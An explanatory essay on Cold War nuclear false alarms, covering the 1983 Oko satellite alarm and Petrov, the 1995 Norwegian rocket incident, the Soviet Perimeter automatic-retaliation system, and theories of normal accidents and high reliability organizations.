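Each Oko satellite circled the Earth twice a day on a long, narrow orbit. At its highest point, almost 40,000 kilometers above the Northern Hemisphere, its view toward the American missile fields skimmed the edge of the Earth. This grazing view had two advantages. A rising missile soon appeared against black space, where little else gives off heat. Sunlight reflected from the ground or low clouds also had to pass through a lot of air, which absorbed much of it before it reached the satellite.

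Forden and colleagues believe that the designers strengthened this second effect with a filter. Rocket exhaust contains hot water vapor and carbon dioxide, which glow strongly at infrared wavelengths of 2.7 and 4.3 micrometers. The same gases in the cold atmosphere absorb sunlight at those wavelengths, so the Earth looks dark. The Soviet Union accepted later detection in exchange for fewer false alarms. A missile stayed hidden until it reached an altitude of 10 to 15 kilometers at the shorter wavelength, or 30 to 40 at the longer one, so roughly the first minute of its flight went undetected.

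On the night of the alarm, the satellite Cosmos 1382 was near the top of its orbit, and a line from it through the missile field at Malmstrom would have pointed at the sun. High clouds over the base could then have reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensor. They lay above most of the air that would normally have absorbed the light. Clouds also usually scatter sunlight in every direction, so little of it reaches any one observer, but near the autumn equinox the sun, the missile field and the satellite could line up so that the clouds acted as mirrors. The sensor would have received many times more light than from ordinary scattering, and the light would have looked like a missile plume. As other clouds began to reflect light in the same way, the computer counted more launches.

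If this is right, a single cause produced all five reported launches, so the later reports did not corroborate the first. The computer, however, treated the five reports as a growing attack.

Two pieces of evidence support the reconstruction. A high-level commission investigated the alarm and reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting conditions. In 1984, the Soviet Union began keeping an Oko satellite in geostationary orbit over the Atlantic. This satellite viewed the missile fields from a different direction, so a reflection that dazzled one satellite would miss the other. Forden and colleagues regard the new satellite as consistent with their account.

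The second piece of evidence is weaker than it looks, because the plan for a geostationary satellite predated the alarm. Podvig's history of the system shows that the Soviet Union applied for the orbital position in 1981 and planned to start using it in 1982. Such a satellite was also useful as a backup when others failed. The alarm may still have hastened the plan.

Forden and colleagues also cite no weather record showing high clouds over Malmstrom that day. Chatham House writes that readings from other Oko satellites matched the first warning. A reflection that depends on one satellite's exact position would not easily explain that match. Petrov may have misremembered this, or the computer may have presented one satellite's data in more than one place. Sunlight is still by far the most likely cause, but the idea that clouds reflected it like a mirror is an informed inference.

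### Who stood above Petrov

There were several levels of command above Petrov, although many retellings describe him as the only person standing between the computer and a nuclear war. Serpukhov-15 reported to the command post of the early-warning army, which reported to the main command center of the Air Defense Forces, which reported to the General Staff. Only the General Staff could begin the procedure for using nuclear weapons.

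The alarm also did not need Petrov's approval to move up this chain. In 2000, Forden and colleagues thought it possible that the computers had sent it to the General Staff automatically, because Petrov seemed to remember the General Staff calling him for more information. Podvig now considers this likely. If so, Petrov could not have stopped the warning by keeping quiet, because his superiors already had it. He added his judgment that it was wrong, which took some courage, since he was contradicting a system the military had just accepted into service.

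Petrov's superiors could not have launched missiles quickly either, because the leadership first had to give the preliminary command that made a launch physically possible. To get it, the duty officer at the General Staff would have had to arrange a conference call, almost certainly with the general secretary, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff. Even with that command, the General Staff would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before asking for a launch order.

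This procedure grew out of a decision in the late 1960s, when a government commission settling a dispute between rival missile designers recommended that the Soviet Union plan to absorb an attack and then retaliate. The planners considered launch on warning and rejected it. American missiles in the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos, and Soviet radars detected incoming missiles late because they stood on Soviet soil, unlike the American radars in Greenland and Britain. The Oko satellites could detect a launch earlier than any radar, but Podvig argues that they did not give the leadership more time to decide, presumably because a careful leader would still have wanted the radars to confirm the attack.

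Soviet planners also expected to need very few surviving missiles to retaliate. According to one document, they assumed about 15 percent of the mobile launchers would survive an attack and could destroy 80 targets in the United States. A leader who believed this had less reason to hurry than an American president who feared losing the missiles in his silos. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began preparing to fire while an attack was still under way, and strengthened its missiles so they could launch after warheads had hit neighboring silos.

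Earlier false alarms had also reached the General Staff without setting off this procedure. In January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran the computer in training mode while showing the system to a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. The data simulated a Chinese missile attack, and the alarm went to every higher command center. The early-warning army called it off about seven minutes before the missiles would have landed. In March 1979, a computer processed a practice track of an American missile as real. Some years before, a technical fault had sent an order to go on combat alert to about 30 command centers of the missile forces. Only one obeyed, because officers at the others recognized the mistake.

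Podvig concludes that the higher command centers would probably have recognized the 1983 alarm as false without Petrov's help. He thinks that, at worst, the leadership would have given the preliminary command.

### The case for greater danger

Bruce Blair, a researcher on nuclear command, judged the alarm much more dangerous. Futility Closet's *Close Call* (2009) quotes him calling it "the closest we've come to accidental nuclear war". The AI Incident Database also quotes his view that by 1983 the whole Soviet system was "geared to expect an attack and to retaliate very quickly to it". David Hoffman, the journalist whose interviews with Petrov many later accounts rely on, wrote in The Washington Post's *I Had A Funny Feeling In My Gut* (1999) that the alarm was among the most harrowing incidents of the nuclear age.

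Part of the disagreement is about Soviet launch policy. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a book that Podvig edited, calls a "launch-on-warning strike" the main Soviet option. The next sentence describes a different policy, in which the Soviet Union would decide to use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear strike on its territory. Gennady Khromov's notes, which corrected the book's terminology, support the second description. But in an article for the Carnegie Endowment, Vladimir Dvorkin, a former director of a Russian Defense Ministry research institute, treated launch on warning as a real option for both sides. Podvig accepts that the Soviet system technically allowed launch on warning, but thinks it would have been extremely risky.

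The other part concerns the mood in Moscow. On 1 September, Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into their airspace, killing 269 people. Ground controllers had taken it for an American reconnaissance plane, and Chatham House notes that the pilot reported flashing lights before he was ordered to fire. NATO was about to station new American missiles in Western Europe, where they could reach Soviet targets quickly. Soviet intelligence was also running a program, RYaN, to look for signs of a surprise nuclear attack.

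The downing of the airliner is perhaps the best evidence for Blair's view, because Soviet officers made a fatal mistake on ambiguous information only weeks before the alarm. But far fewer people had to be wrong to shoot down one plane than to launch a nuclear strike, and the Soviet leadership had designed the nuclear launch procedure so that no one would need to rush.

Soviet leaders may also have been less frightened than their public statements suggested. In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Simon Miles used the archives of the Soviet Union and its allies to study Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise held that November that many historians had described as a near-disaster. He found that RYaN was still a small research and development project at the time. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, who was leading the Soviet Union by 1983, told the East German security chief that the United States was preparing for war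 but was not willing to start one. In June 1983 he warned a visiting American diplomat that war might come through miscalculation. A leader with these views would have had grounds to doubt a report of five missiles, although nobody knows how he would have reacted in the middle of the night.

The small number of apparent missiles was also lucky. Forden suggests that if the reflections had produced hundreds of apparent launches, the Soviet Union might have fired by mistake, although it would have had to abandon its practice of waiting for explosions first. Petrov would have lost his best argument, that nobody starts a war with five missiles, and the officers above him would have seen what looked like the kind of attack they had trained for.

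Podvig concedes that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had kept quiet or confirmed the attack. He thinks Petrov deserves the praise because Petrov did not know either. The available evidence favors Podvig's view that a launch was very unlikely, so it does not justify saying that Petrov saved the world. Still, if Petrov had confirmed the alarm, officials at every level above him would have had one less reason to doubt it.

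### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

Early on 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from the island of Andøya, off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. It climbed to about 1,500 kilometers. A Russian warning radar on the Kola Peninsula detected it, and the system apparently raised an alarm.

Forden and colleagues explain why the radar could not distinguish the rocket from a Trident, a nuclear missile that American submarines carry. The rocket dropped its first two stages below the radar's horizon, out of the operators' view. Its third stage also burned out below the horizon, but the spent stage kept rising and came into view behind the rocket, much as a Trident's discarded first stage would. The fourth stage then matched the speed and height of a Trident's second stage. The rocket also shed its nose cone at about the same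 height as a Trident would.

It was flying away from Russia but crossed the path that missiles from the main American fields would take to Moscow. A nuclear explosion at high altitude there could have blinded the Russian radars just before a larger attack. Submarines in the Atlantic could have destroyed Moscow less than ten minutes after the radars detected their missiles.

Accounts of what happened in Moscow differ sharply. President Boris Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his "black suitcase", a terminal that connected him to his military commanders, for the first time. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) collects later judgments. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called it the most dangerous moment of the missile age. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, wrote that the alarm reached the suitcase, but that officials assessed it within minutes and it reportedly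 never reached the launch crews. Dvorkin, who takes launch on warning seriously as an option, said he saw no danger in the incident.

Podvig has become more skeptical over time. In *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* (2004), he wrote that the alarm seemed to have gone all the way up the chain of command. In 2020 he told Russia Matters that it was highly unlikely to have reached Yeltsin, and he rated the danger at three out of ten. In his 2025 paper, he points out that no knowledgeable source without a stake in the matter has confirmed that anyone activated the suitcases that day. Some evidence, including a message from Blair, suggests that officials showed Yeltsin how his worked the next day.

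Several people had reasons to exaggerate. The war in Chechnya had embarrassed the Russian army, and the newspaper *Kommersant* suggested at the time that Yeltsin wanted to remind the West of Russia's nuclear power. *Izvestia* later reported that the warning forces were trying to avoid a takeover by another branch of the military and welcomed a chance to show they were useful.

The Oko satellites, which caused the false alarm in 1983, probably helped to resolve the one in January 1995. Russia had a full set of them by then, so its leaders could see that no missiles had left the American land bases. Forden wrote that Russia was for a few moments "poised" to launch a full-scale attack, but he also thought that Yeltsin's display must have shown that no massive attack was coming. The satellites could not rule out an attack from submarines, which may be why the Russians reportedly followed the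 rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert.

Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice apparently never reached the radar operators. Norway later changed its procedure. No account mentions anyone giving the preliminary command. Even if Yeltsin's story is true, Russia was at least two decisions away from launching a missile.

### What memories and partial archives can establish

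Petrov is a good witness to what happened in the control room. He told the same basic story to several journalists, and General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile-defense forces in 1983, had independently made the incident public in the early 1990s. Petrov's complaint that the military had rushed Oko into service also fits the record of satellite failures.

His memory of his own motives is less reliable. In 2015 he told TIME that he had not wanted to be responsible for starting a third world war, but in the Los Angeles Times interview that year he said he had not had time to think about that. He also had a grievance. Votintsev praised him at first, but investigators then criticized him for not writing down events as they happened, and he believed they wanted someone to blame for the designers' mistakes. He did not claim to have saved the world, and said in 2004 that foreigners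 tended to exaggerate his heroism.

Petrov could not observe what happened higher in the chain of command, and neither could the journalists who interviewed him. Outsiders know the investigating commission's findings mainly through Votintsev's memoir. One semi-official Russian history places the alarm in July 1983, probably by mistake. The archives Miles used are better evidence of what Soviet leaders said to one another and to their allies, but they concern the political mood of the period and a different event. They do not record how the duty officers at the General Staff reacted to the alarm on 26 September, which is the information most needed to judge how dangerous it was.

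More of the participants in the 1995 event were still available when researchers began asking about it. In *The closest we came to nuclear war*, Benoît Pelopidas describes a workshop he held in London on the event's twentieth anniversary, where Norwegians, Americans and Russians who had taken part in it met for the first time. Podvig relies partly on that workshop when he doubts Yeltsin's story. But the participants were recalling a single morning 20 years earlier, and the Russian government has never published its own account.

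## Testimony about Perimeter, the Soviet system for automatic retaliation

Soviet planners intended to absorb a nuclear attack and then retaliate, but the attack might kill everyone with the authority to order retaliation, especially since so few people held it. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* explains that if the top leaders and the central command post were lost together, the surviving missiles might never receive an order.

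*Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (Khodorkovsky, 2026) dates the start of work on Perimeter to the 1970s. Mikhail Khodorkovsky is an exiled opponent of the Russian government and the founder of the Dossier Center, which helped investigate the system in 2026. Perimeter's first command rocket flew in 1979, although some popular accounts, such as one by Gizmodo, trace the system to the 1980s. In that decade, more accurate American submarine missiles threatened to cut Soviet warning time to about three minutes. Those missiles may have made the project more urgent, but they cannot have started it.

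A simpler solution was predelegation, which means authorizing lower commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. It would have made retaliation more certain, but it would also have given many officers the power to start a nuclear war. Perimeter was a narrow form of predelegation in which authority would pass to one small crew in a bunker, and only after equipment had confirmed that an attack had happened and that the leaders were out of reach.

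### Command rockets and a buried crew

A command rocket carries a radio transmitter instead of a warhead. As it flies over the missile fields, it broadcasts the launch order and the authorization codes for 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles in silos can launch when they receive the signal, without any action by their crews. In later versions the signal also reaches mobile launchers, submarines and bombers, according to Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*

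The first command rocket flew on 26 December 1979 with a dummy transmitter, according to the reference site Missilery.info. It climbed to about 4,000 kilometers but traveled only 4,500 kilometers downrange. A transmitter that high stays in view of a large part of the country for a long time. The military set aside ten rockets for flight tests and was satisfied after seven launches.

In some tests, the rocket's signal launched real missiles. Smith, in *Russia's Doomsday Machine was real*, describes a launch from Kapustin Yar in southern Russia on 13 November 1984, followed about forty minutes later by the launch of an intercontinental missile from its silo in Kazakhstan. The tests are good evidence that one rocket could launch others by radio, but they do not show who or what would have launched the first rocket in a war.

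Perimeter entered service in January 1985. The original command rockets stood in silos. The military later added mobile ones, Gorn and Sirena, built from the Pioneer and Topol missiles.

The system also needed evidence of an attack. Its sensors detected the ground shaking, radiation and jump in air pressure that a nuclear explosion causes. According to Gizmodo, it also monitored military radio frequencies and may have been able to check whether people were still alive at command posts. Using several kinds of sensor helps prevent false alarms from natural causes, as dual phenomenology does in early warning. An earthquake, for instance, shakes the ground but releases no burst of radiation.

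The crew would wait in a bunker built to survive the attack. One bunker, code-named Grot ("grotto"), lies inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. Construction began in 1982, according to a unit history that Podvig has published in translation, which also mentions the "radio transparency" of the rock. West Hawaii Today (2012) reports that in November 1983 Colonel Valery Yarynich, a communications specialist, spent ten days in a waterlogged tunnel there trying to send a radio signal to the outside, and succeeded. Podvig notes that the mountain holds one of several reserve command posts, some of which are aircraft.

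### The conditions for a launch

The best-known account of Perimeter's logic comes from Nicholas Thompson's 2009 article in *Wired*, for which Yarynich was the main source. Once the leadership had switched the system on, its sensors monitored Soviet soil for nuclear explosions. If they detected one, the system checked for a working link to the General Staff. If a link was open, and between 15 minutes and an hour passed without further signs of attack, the system shut down on the assumption that someone was still alive to give orders. If every link was dead, launch authority passed to the crew in the bunker, who had to decide whether to launch the command rockets.

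*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* gives nearly the same conditions and connects the first to the ordinary chain of command. The supreme commander would probably authorize this kind of retaliation when he gave the preliminary command.

| Condition | Satellite false alarm | One accidental explosion, links intact | Decapitating strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders have switched the system on | Perhaps | Probably only in a crisis | Yes, if they acted in time |
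| Sensors detect a nuclear explosion | No | Yes | Yes |
| All links to the General Staff are dead | No | No | Yes |
| Result | No launch | Shutdown after 15 to 60 minutes | The crew may launch the command rockets |

If a satellite mistook sunlight for missiles, as one did in 1983, frightened leaders might respond by switching Perimeter on. No missiles would land, so the sensors would detect nothing and the crew would never receive authority to launch. The main harm would be that the forces were at higher readiness for no reason. A mistake could also raise readiness without a frightened leader. In his book, Yarynich described how the missile forces' command center once issued a preliminary command in error, apparently the false order of the 1970s to go on combat alert.

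If a warhead exploded by accident at a Soviet base on an ordinary day, the system would be off and would not respond. During a crisis it might be on, and its sensors would correctly detect a nuclear explosion. The open link to the General Staff would then prevent a launch. But an explosion near Moscow could both set off the sensors and cut the links, leaving the crew as the only safeguard. This would be a common-cause failure, in which one event meets two conditions that are supposed to check each other. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation warned that a system like this could turn "a single accident into nuclear holocaust". That could happen only if the system were on, the links failed and the crew decided to launch.

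In a real decapitating strike, all the conditions can be met, and the crew can order retaliation by whatever missiles have survived. But someone must have switched the system on first. A submarine's missiles could reach Moscow within minutes and kill the leaders before they switched Perimeter on. Leaders could avoid this by switching it on early in a crisis, but then it would be on when an accident was most likely to look like an attack.

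### How American command rockets differed

The United States had command rockets before the Soviet Union did. Its Emergency Rocket Communications System was in service from 1963 to 1991, for most of that time on Minuteman missiles in Missouri. Officers would record a launch message in the transmitter, and the rocket would broadcast it to bombers and missile crews within range. No sensor could trigger the system, and nobody gained new authority from it. The Americans dealt with the danger of decapitation partly by keeping a general aboard a flying command post at all times from 1961 to 1990.

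Most experts say the Soviet rockets also launched only on a person's order. In the Soviet system, however, sensors and communication checks determined when that person gained the authority to give it. The American broadcast went to crews, who still had to check the codes and turn their keys. A Soviet silo missile could launch directly on the rocket's signal, so the officers at the silos had no chance to refuse.

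### Where the accounts come from

Bruce Blair made Perimeter public in *The New York Times* in October 1993. He called it a doomsday machine and wrote that it could fire a massive salvo "without any participation by local crews". The local crews are the ones at the silos, so people in a bunker could still make the decision to launch. Yarynich, who according to Khodorkovsky had been Blair's source, later made clear that people in the protected command post kept the final decision.

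Yarynich is the most important witness. He served in the Strategic Rocket Forces and on the General Staff, and he helped build Perimeter. His book *C3* (2003) discusses Soviet and American command systems and was meant to open the subject to public discussion. He took some risk by talking. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009) cites Thompson's report that Yarynich worried about his safety, and that another Russian who had spoken to Americans about the system had died after a mysterious fall down a flight of stairs.

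Most of the other accounts depend to some extent on Yarynich. The notes to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* say that there is almost no information about the Russian command system, and they list a 1995 book by Blair and two 1994 works by Yarynich among the few sources. The agreement between Blair, Podvig's book and *Wired* about the bunker crew may therefore come from one well-informed man's account.

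David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand*, which won a Pulitzer Prize, draws on somewhat broader evidence. Hoffman also knew Yarynich, but he relied heavily on the papers of Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee staff member who kept detailed technical notebooks, according to the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*. Papers written at the time are better evidence of what officials planned than memories are. They reveal less about what a crew would have done, because no crew ever had to make that decision.

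### Was it ever fully automatic?

Experts agree that a command rocket's signal could automatically launch a missile from its silo, but they disagree about whether the command rockets themselves could launch without a human decision.

The designers did consider such a version. A leader who saw the first signs of an attack would activate Perimeter in advance, and it would launch the command rockets automatically unless it received an order to stop within a set time. The leader could cancel the launch if the warning proved false, but it would go ahead if the leader had been killed. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* reports that the planners rejected this version because the process might prove impossible to stop. A broken radio link would have had the same effect as a dead leader, so lost contact alone would have led to a nuclear strike. In the version Yarynich describes,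 lost contact has no effect unless there are also explosions.

The idea of fully automatic retaliation came up again after the safer version was in service. In a 1985 memo, Oleg Belyakov, head of the Central Committee's defense industry department, complained that a proposal for it was not getting enough attention. Under the proposal, leaders would switch on the automatic mode when nuclear war seemed imminent and tell the adversary that they had done so. The memo is probably the best single piece of evidence in the dispute, because Belyakov would have had no reason to complain if the system already worked that way.

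Former Soviet officials gave American interviewers conflicting accounts in the early 1990s. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, described a system for use only in a crisis, in which light, radioactivity and air pressure would together trigger the launch of all missiles, even if every leader was dead. Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, said his colleagues had designed an automatic system, but the chief of the General Staff had rejected it on Korobushin's advice. The two men may have been describing different projects, or Korobushin may have left out the bunker crew.

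Part of the dispute is over what "Perimeter" refers to. Podvig uses the name only for the command rockets and their communications, while many writers also include the sensors and the bunker. In 2006 he wrote that the Soviet Union never built an automatic doomsday machine and that Perimeter "did not and does not have an 'automatic response'". *No, the Soviets Did NOT Build a "Doomsday Machine"*, a 2009 post on the blog Sovietologist, relied on this to criticize *Wired*'s choice of words, and added that the classic doomsday machine was meant to make the whole world uninhabitable. Perimeter could launch only the weapons that survived an American attack.

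Podvig's latest account goes further than his earlier one, saying that the system could have worked automatically in the 1980s, although the military did not use this ability. Once the leaders had given the preliminary command, equipment could in principle have carried out the remaining steps when it confirmed an attack. The two accounts are compatible if the earlier one described how the military ran the system. The change still matters because a system that needs only a different setting to become automatic is closer to a doomsday machine than one that would need new equipment.

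The Soviet Union probably considered full automation at least twice and never used it. The evidence that it never used it is weaker, consisting mainly of Yarynich's testimony and one memo from 1985, and does not cover the last years of the Soviet Union or anything since.

### Is it in service now?

Russian commanders have confirmed that Perimeter still exists. In December 2011 Sergei Karakayev, commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that it was on combat duty. He described it as a way of reaching launchers when no other signal could, which fits Podvig's description of it as a backup communications channel. In 2018 Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the same forces, said the military had improved the system but warned that an American first strike might leave few missiles for it to launch.

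The best-known recent remark about Perimeter came from Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president who is now deputy chairman of the country's Security Council, but it contains almost no information about the system. During a quarrel on social media on 31 July 2025, he told President Trump to remember how dangerous the "Dead Hand" could be, and jokingly said it does not exist in nature. Trump announced the next day that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move closer to Russia. The exchange shows that Russian politicians now use the system as a threat, but it gives no reason to think that anyone had changed its readiness.

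Much more evidence appeared in September 2026. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) reports on a joint investigation with *The Sunday Times* and the Dossier Center. The reporters collected more than two million Russian military procurement documents and found that large amounts of building material had gone to the Kosvinsky Kamen bunker between 2018 and 2024. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) says that the project used about 20,000 tonnes of steel and that the plans include at least 24 underground chambers.

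Podvig accepts that Russia has greatly expanded the bunker but rejects the word "reactivated", because nobody had ever switched the system off. The unit history supports him, since it shows that the site had been operating for some time. A Russian colonel wrote in 2025 that the facility had gone on combat duty in 2023, after years of trial operation, which seems to count against Podvig's view, but he may have meant the new equipment. Perimeter could have remained in service throughout, since it had other command posts.

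The evidence on whether a person must still give the launch order comes from Viktor Khalin's testimony, because the hardware alone cannot show it. Khalin, a retired major general who helped develop Perimeter and returned in the mid-2000s to lead work on a new control component, wrote in a veterans' newspaper that the modernized system can work "both in automated and in automatic mode". In the automated mode, a person makes the final decision. In the automatic mode, as Khodorkovsky explains, leaders must still activate the system, but after that a launch can follow without a new human decision. Khalin knows the equipment, but he also had reason to be proud of it. He was describing a technical capability that Russia may never have chosen to use.

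Podvig thinks the difference between the modes matters less than it seems, because an officer deep in a mountain with orders to turn a key when a red light comes on does much the same thing as a wire from the light to the key. Podvig himself mentions evidence against this, the erroneous preliminary command of the 1970s. Nearly all the officers who received it recognized a mistake and did not carry it out, which a wire could not have done. But they were working in peacetime with their telephones intact. A crew that gained authority through Perimeter would have lost contact with the General Staff and would have instruments indicating nuclear explosions, so it would have much less reason to doubt the order and few ways to check it.

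He worries more about automation at an earlier stage, when people assess the warning and decide whether to give the preliminary command. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* suggests that if the satellites reported enough signs of an attack, the signal might go to the highest levels automatically, without confirmation by duty officers. A mistake at this stage would come before the sensors had searched for explosions, but Perimeter could not act on it unless they then detected some.

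Russian state media have since discussed the system openly. *Expert Khodarenok Explained What the Russian Perimeter System Is For* (Tyulyubaeva, 2026) reported a retired colonel's assurance that Perimeter would activate the nuclear forces if Russia had suffered nuclear strikes and lost contact with its leaders. The colonel did not mention a crew. *Insurance against apocalypse*, published on 4 December by the Belarusian state newspaper's SB News, called the *Sunday Times* story propaganda but described Perimeter's existence as "a confirmed fact". Neither account establishes whether the automatic mode is in use.

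### Did it make war less likely?

Yarynich believed that Perimeter made a mistaken launch less likely, and he told *Wired* that the system exists "to avoid a tragic mistake." A leader who receives an uncertain warning may fear that he has to fire at once or lose the chance. With Perimeter, he can switch the system on and wait. If the warning is false, no explosions follow and he can switch it off. If it is true, retaliation will follow even if he dies.

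Suppose a leader receives a warning of nuclear attack. Let p be the chance that the warning is true, and q the chance that he will lose the ability to retaliate if he waits. Let R be the value he places on retaliating against a real attack, and W the harm he sees in starting a nuclear war by mistake. Firing at once is tempting only if p × q × R is greater than (1 − p) × W. If he thinks the warning is as likely to be true as false, which is how Petrov later described his own odds, the condition becomes q × R greater than W. If q is 0.8, he will fire if he values retaliation more than 1.25 times as much as avoiding a mistaken war. If Perimeter reduces q to 0.1, he will fire only if he values retaliation more than ten times as much.

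Yarynich's argument is sound, but only if the leader knows about Perimeter and trusts it. There is little evidence that the system ever affected a decision. It was not yet in service during the alarm of September 1983, so it cannot explain Soviet caution that night, and the main accounts of the 1995 Norwegian rocket alarm do not mention anyone being reassured by it. Around 1970, years before the first command rocket flew, the Soviet Union had already adopted a policy of retaliating after impact. Perimeter probably made that policy easier to keep, which is a smaller effect than Yarynich claimed.

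A leader who regards the preliminary command as a safe way to buy time may also give it more readily. Each time he does, the forces move closer to launch, and the only remaining safeguards are the sensors, the communication links and the crew. Radiation and pressure sensors near a damaged nuclear site could give misleading readings. Sabotage or conventional bombing could cut the links in a war that had not yet become nuclear. These failures would have to happen together to produce a false launch, but war makes that more likely. The National Security Archive cites Hoffman's account that Blair, on learning of the system, was uneasy that it left launch orders to so few people "with so much automation".

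The other main objection was that a threat of certain retaliation can deter an attack only if the enemy knows about it, and the Soviet Union never announced Perimeter. James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, apparently had not heard of it when Thompson asked him. "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that," he said. Secrecy does not undermine Yarynich's argument, because a secret system can still reassure the leaders who own it. But it meant that the Soviet Union accepted the system's risks without the deterrence that public knowledge might have brought. Belyakov's memo suggests that some officials saw the problem, since the automatic version he wanted included a warning to the adversary.

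Yarynich did not think Perimeter had removed the danger of a hasty launch. After he retired, he campaigned for Russia and the United States to take their missiles off high alert, according to an obituary by People for Nuclear Disarmament NSW. He also helped write "One Hundred Nuclear Wars", an article in *Foreign Affairs* based on 100 simulated nuclear exchanges. The simulations suggested that opponents of lower alert levels were mistaken to fear that, in a crisis, the two countries would race to make their missiles ready again and the side that finished first would be tempted to strike.

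## Theories of accident and of deterrence by automation

Both Blair's unease about Perimeter and Yarynich's confidence in it have theoretical support. Sociologists, political scientists and engineers have tried to explain why complicated systems fail even when competent people run them, and strategists why a government might want a machine to retaliate despite that risk.

### Normal accidents

The best-known theory of such failures grew out of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut and cut back the emergency cooling. The industry responded with better training, equipment and design. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, the sociologist Charles Perrow called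 these steps useful but minor. "The system caused the accident, not the operators," he wrote in a later book quoted in the blog post *High reliability organizations* (2019).

Perrow blamed the combination of complex interactions and tight coupling. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see at the time. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last, leaving little time to think. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so people there usually have time to correct mistakes. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers understand how one part affects the next. In a system with both properties, small faults will sometimes combine faster than anyone can diagnose them. Perrow called the result a "normal accident" because it comes from the nature of the system, even if it rarely happens.

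Podvig (2014) thinks these terms fit nuclear command, though he complains that people apply them to almost any complicated system. Engineers can make a warhead safe fairly simply. The command system has many more parts, which can interact unpredictably, and it relies on people to make decisions in circumstances they cannot foresee. The chip failure of June 1980 shows both properties. It made routine line checks look like an attack, and within minutes about a hundred bomber crews were starting their engines.

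### The high reliability reply

Researchers at Berkeley studied organizations that rarely fail. *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (La Porte and Consolini, 1991) drew on fieldwork in air traffic control, on the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers and at a Californian electricity company that ran a nuclear plant. All of them did hazardous, tightly coupled work far more reliably than theories of organization predicted. High reliability theorists believe that a well-designed organization can make up for the weaknesses of its members, and do not assume that people are perfectly rational.

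In his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of the American nuclear forces. He considered this a hard test for Perrow's theory, because these forces had never started an accidental war and the military can train and discipline its members more strictly than most employers can.

| Safety measure | High reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
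|---|---|---|
| Redundant checks | Independent channels catch each other's errors | Extra parts add complexity and may fail together |
| Local authority | People closest to a problem can act quickly | Tight coupling also demands central control |
| Training | Staff rehearse failures before they happen | Nobody can rehearse what nobody has imagined |
| Learning | Organizations improve after near-accidents | Staff hide or explain away embarrassing errors |

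Sagan found many more near-accidents than outsiders had known about, and he sided mostly with Perrow. In the conference abstract *Limits of safety*, he gave three reasons why organizations that manage nuclear weapons cannot be fully safe: added safety devices often produce hidden common-cause failures, a failure in one system quickly spreads to others, and the members' own interests limit what they learn from accidents. He still thought the officers had performed better than anyone should have expected, though "with less success than we knew", according to a passage in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*.

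The American alarms of 1979 and 1980 support both theories. Officers with independent sensor data recognized each alarm as false, as high reliability theorists would expect. But nobody kept records of faults inside the computers until June 1980, so the organization had little to learn from.

In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue that findings from high reliability organizations have limited use for complex, high-risk systems. In a related article, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues add that the normal accident and high reliability schools have failed to address each other's arguments, partly because they confuse reliability, which means that a part does what its designers specified, with safety, which means that the system does not cause accidents. The Greenland radar was reliable when it detected echoes from the moon in 1960, since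 it was built to detect echoes, but the warning that followed was false.

### Safeguards that add faults

The most surprising part of Sagan's theory is his argument that adding a backup, the usual remedy for an unreliable part, can create new problems. He calls this "the problem of redundancy problem", a phrase that appears in The American Scholar's *On the Brink*. Each precaution makes the system more complex, and may also encourage people to take more risks because they expect another safeguard to catch their mistakes.

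One of the false alarms that Sagan studied came from a safety measure taken during the Cuban missile crisis. The military had hurriedly turned a radar in New Jersey toward Cuba to provide extra warning. On 28 October 1962, its operators were running a test tape of a missile attack when a satellite came over the horizon, and they reported that a missile was about to hit Florida.

Alan Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, gives examples from other fields of failures in systems with backups. The first space shuttle had four identical main computers and a fifth that ran different software. A correction to an earlier timing error created a 1 in 67 chance that the computers would start out of step. This delayed the launch, and a single computer could not have had the problem. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in 1975, a fire in one cable tray disabled many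 of the backup systems at once. Borning also cites an estimate that 20 to 50 percent of software corrections introduce a new error.

Even a few shared faults can cancel much of the benefit of a second sensor. In the earlier example, satellites and radars each give a false alarm on one day in a thousand, and if their errors are independent, both do so on the same day only once in a million days. If just one in a hundred of each sensor's false alarms comes from a fault that affects both, they will give a false alarm together about once in 91,000 days, which is 11 times as often.

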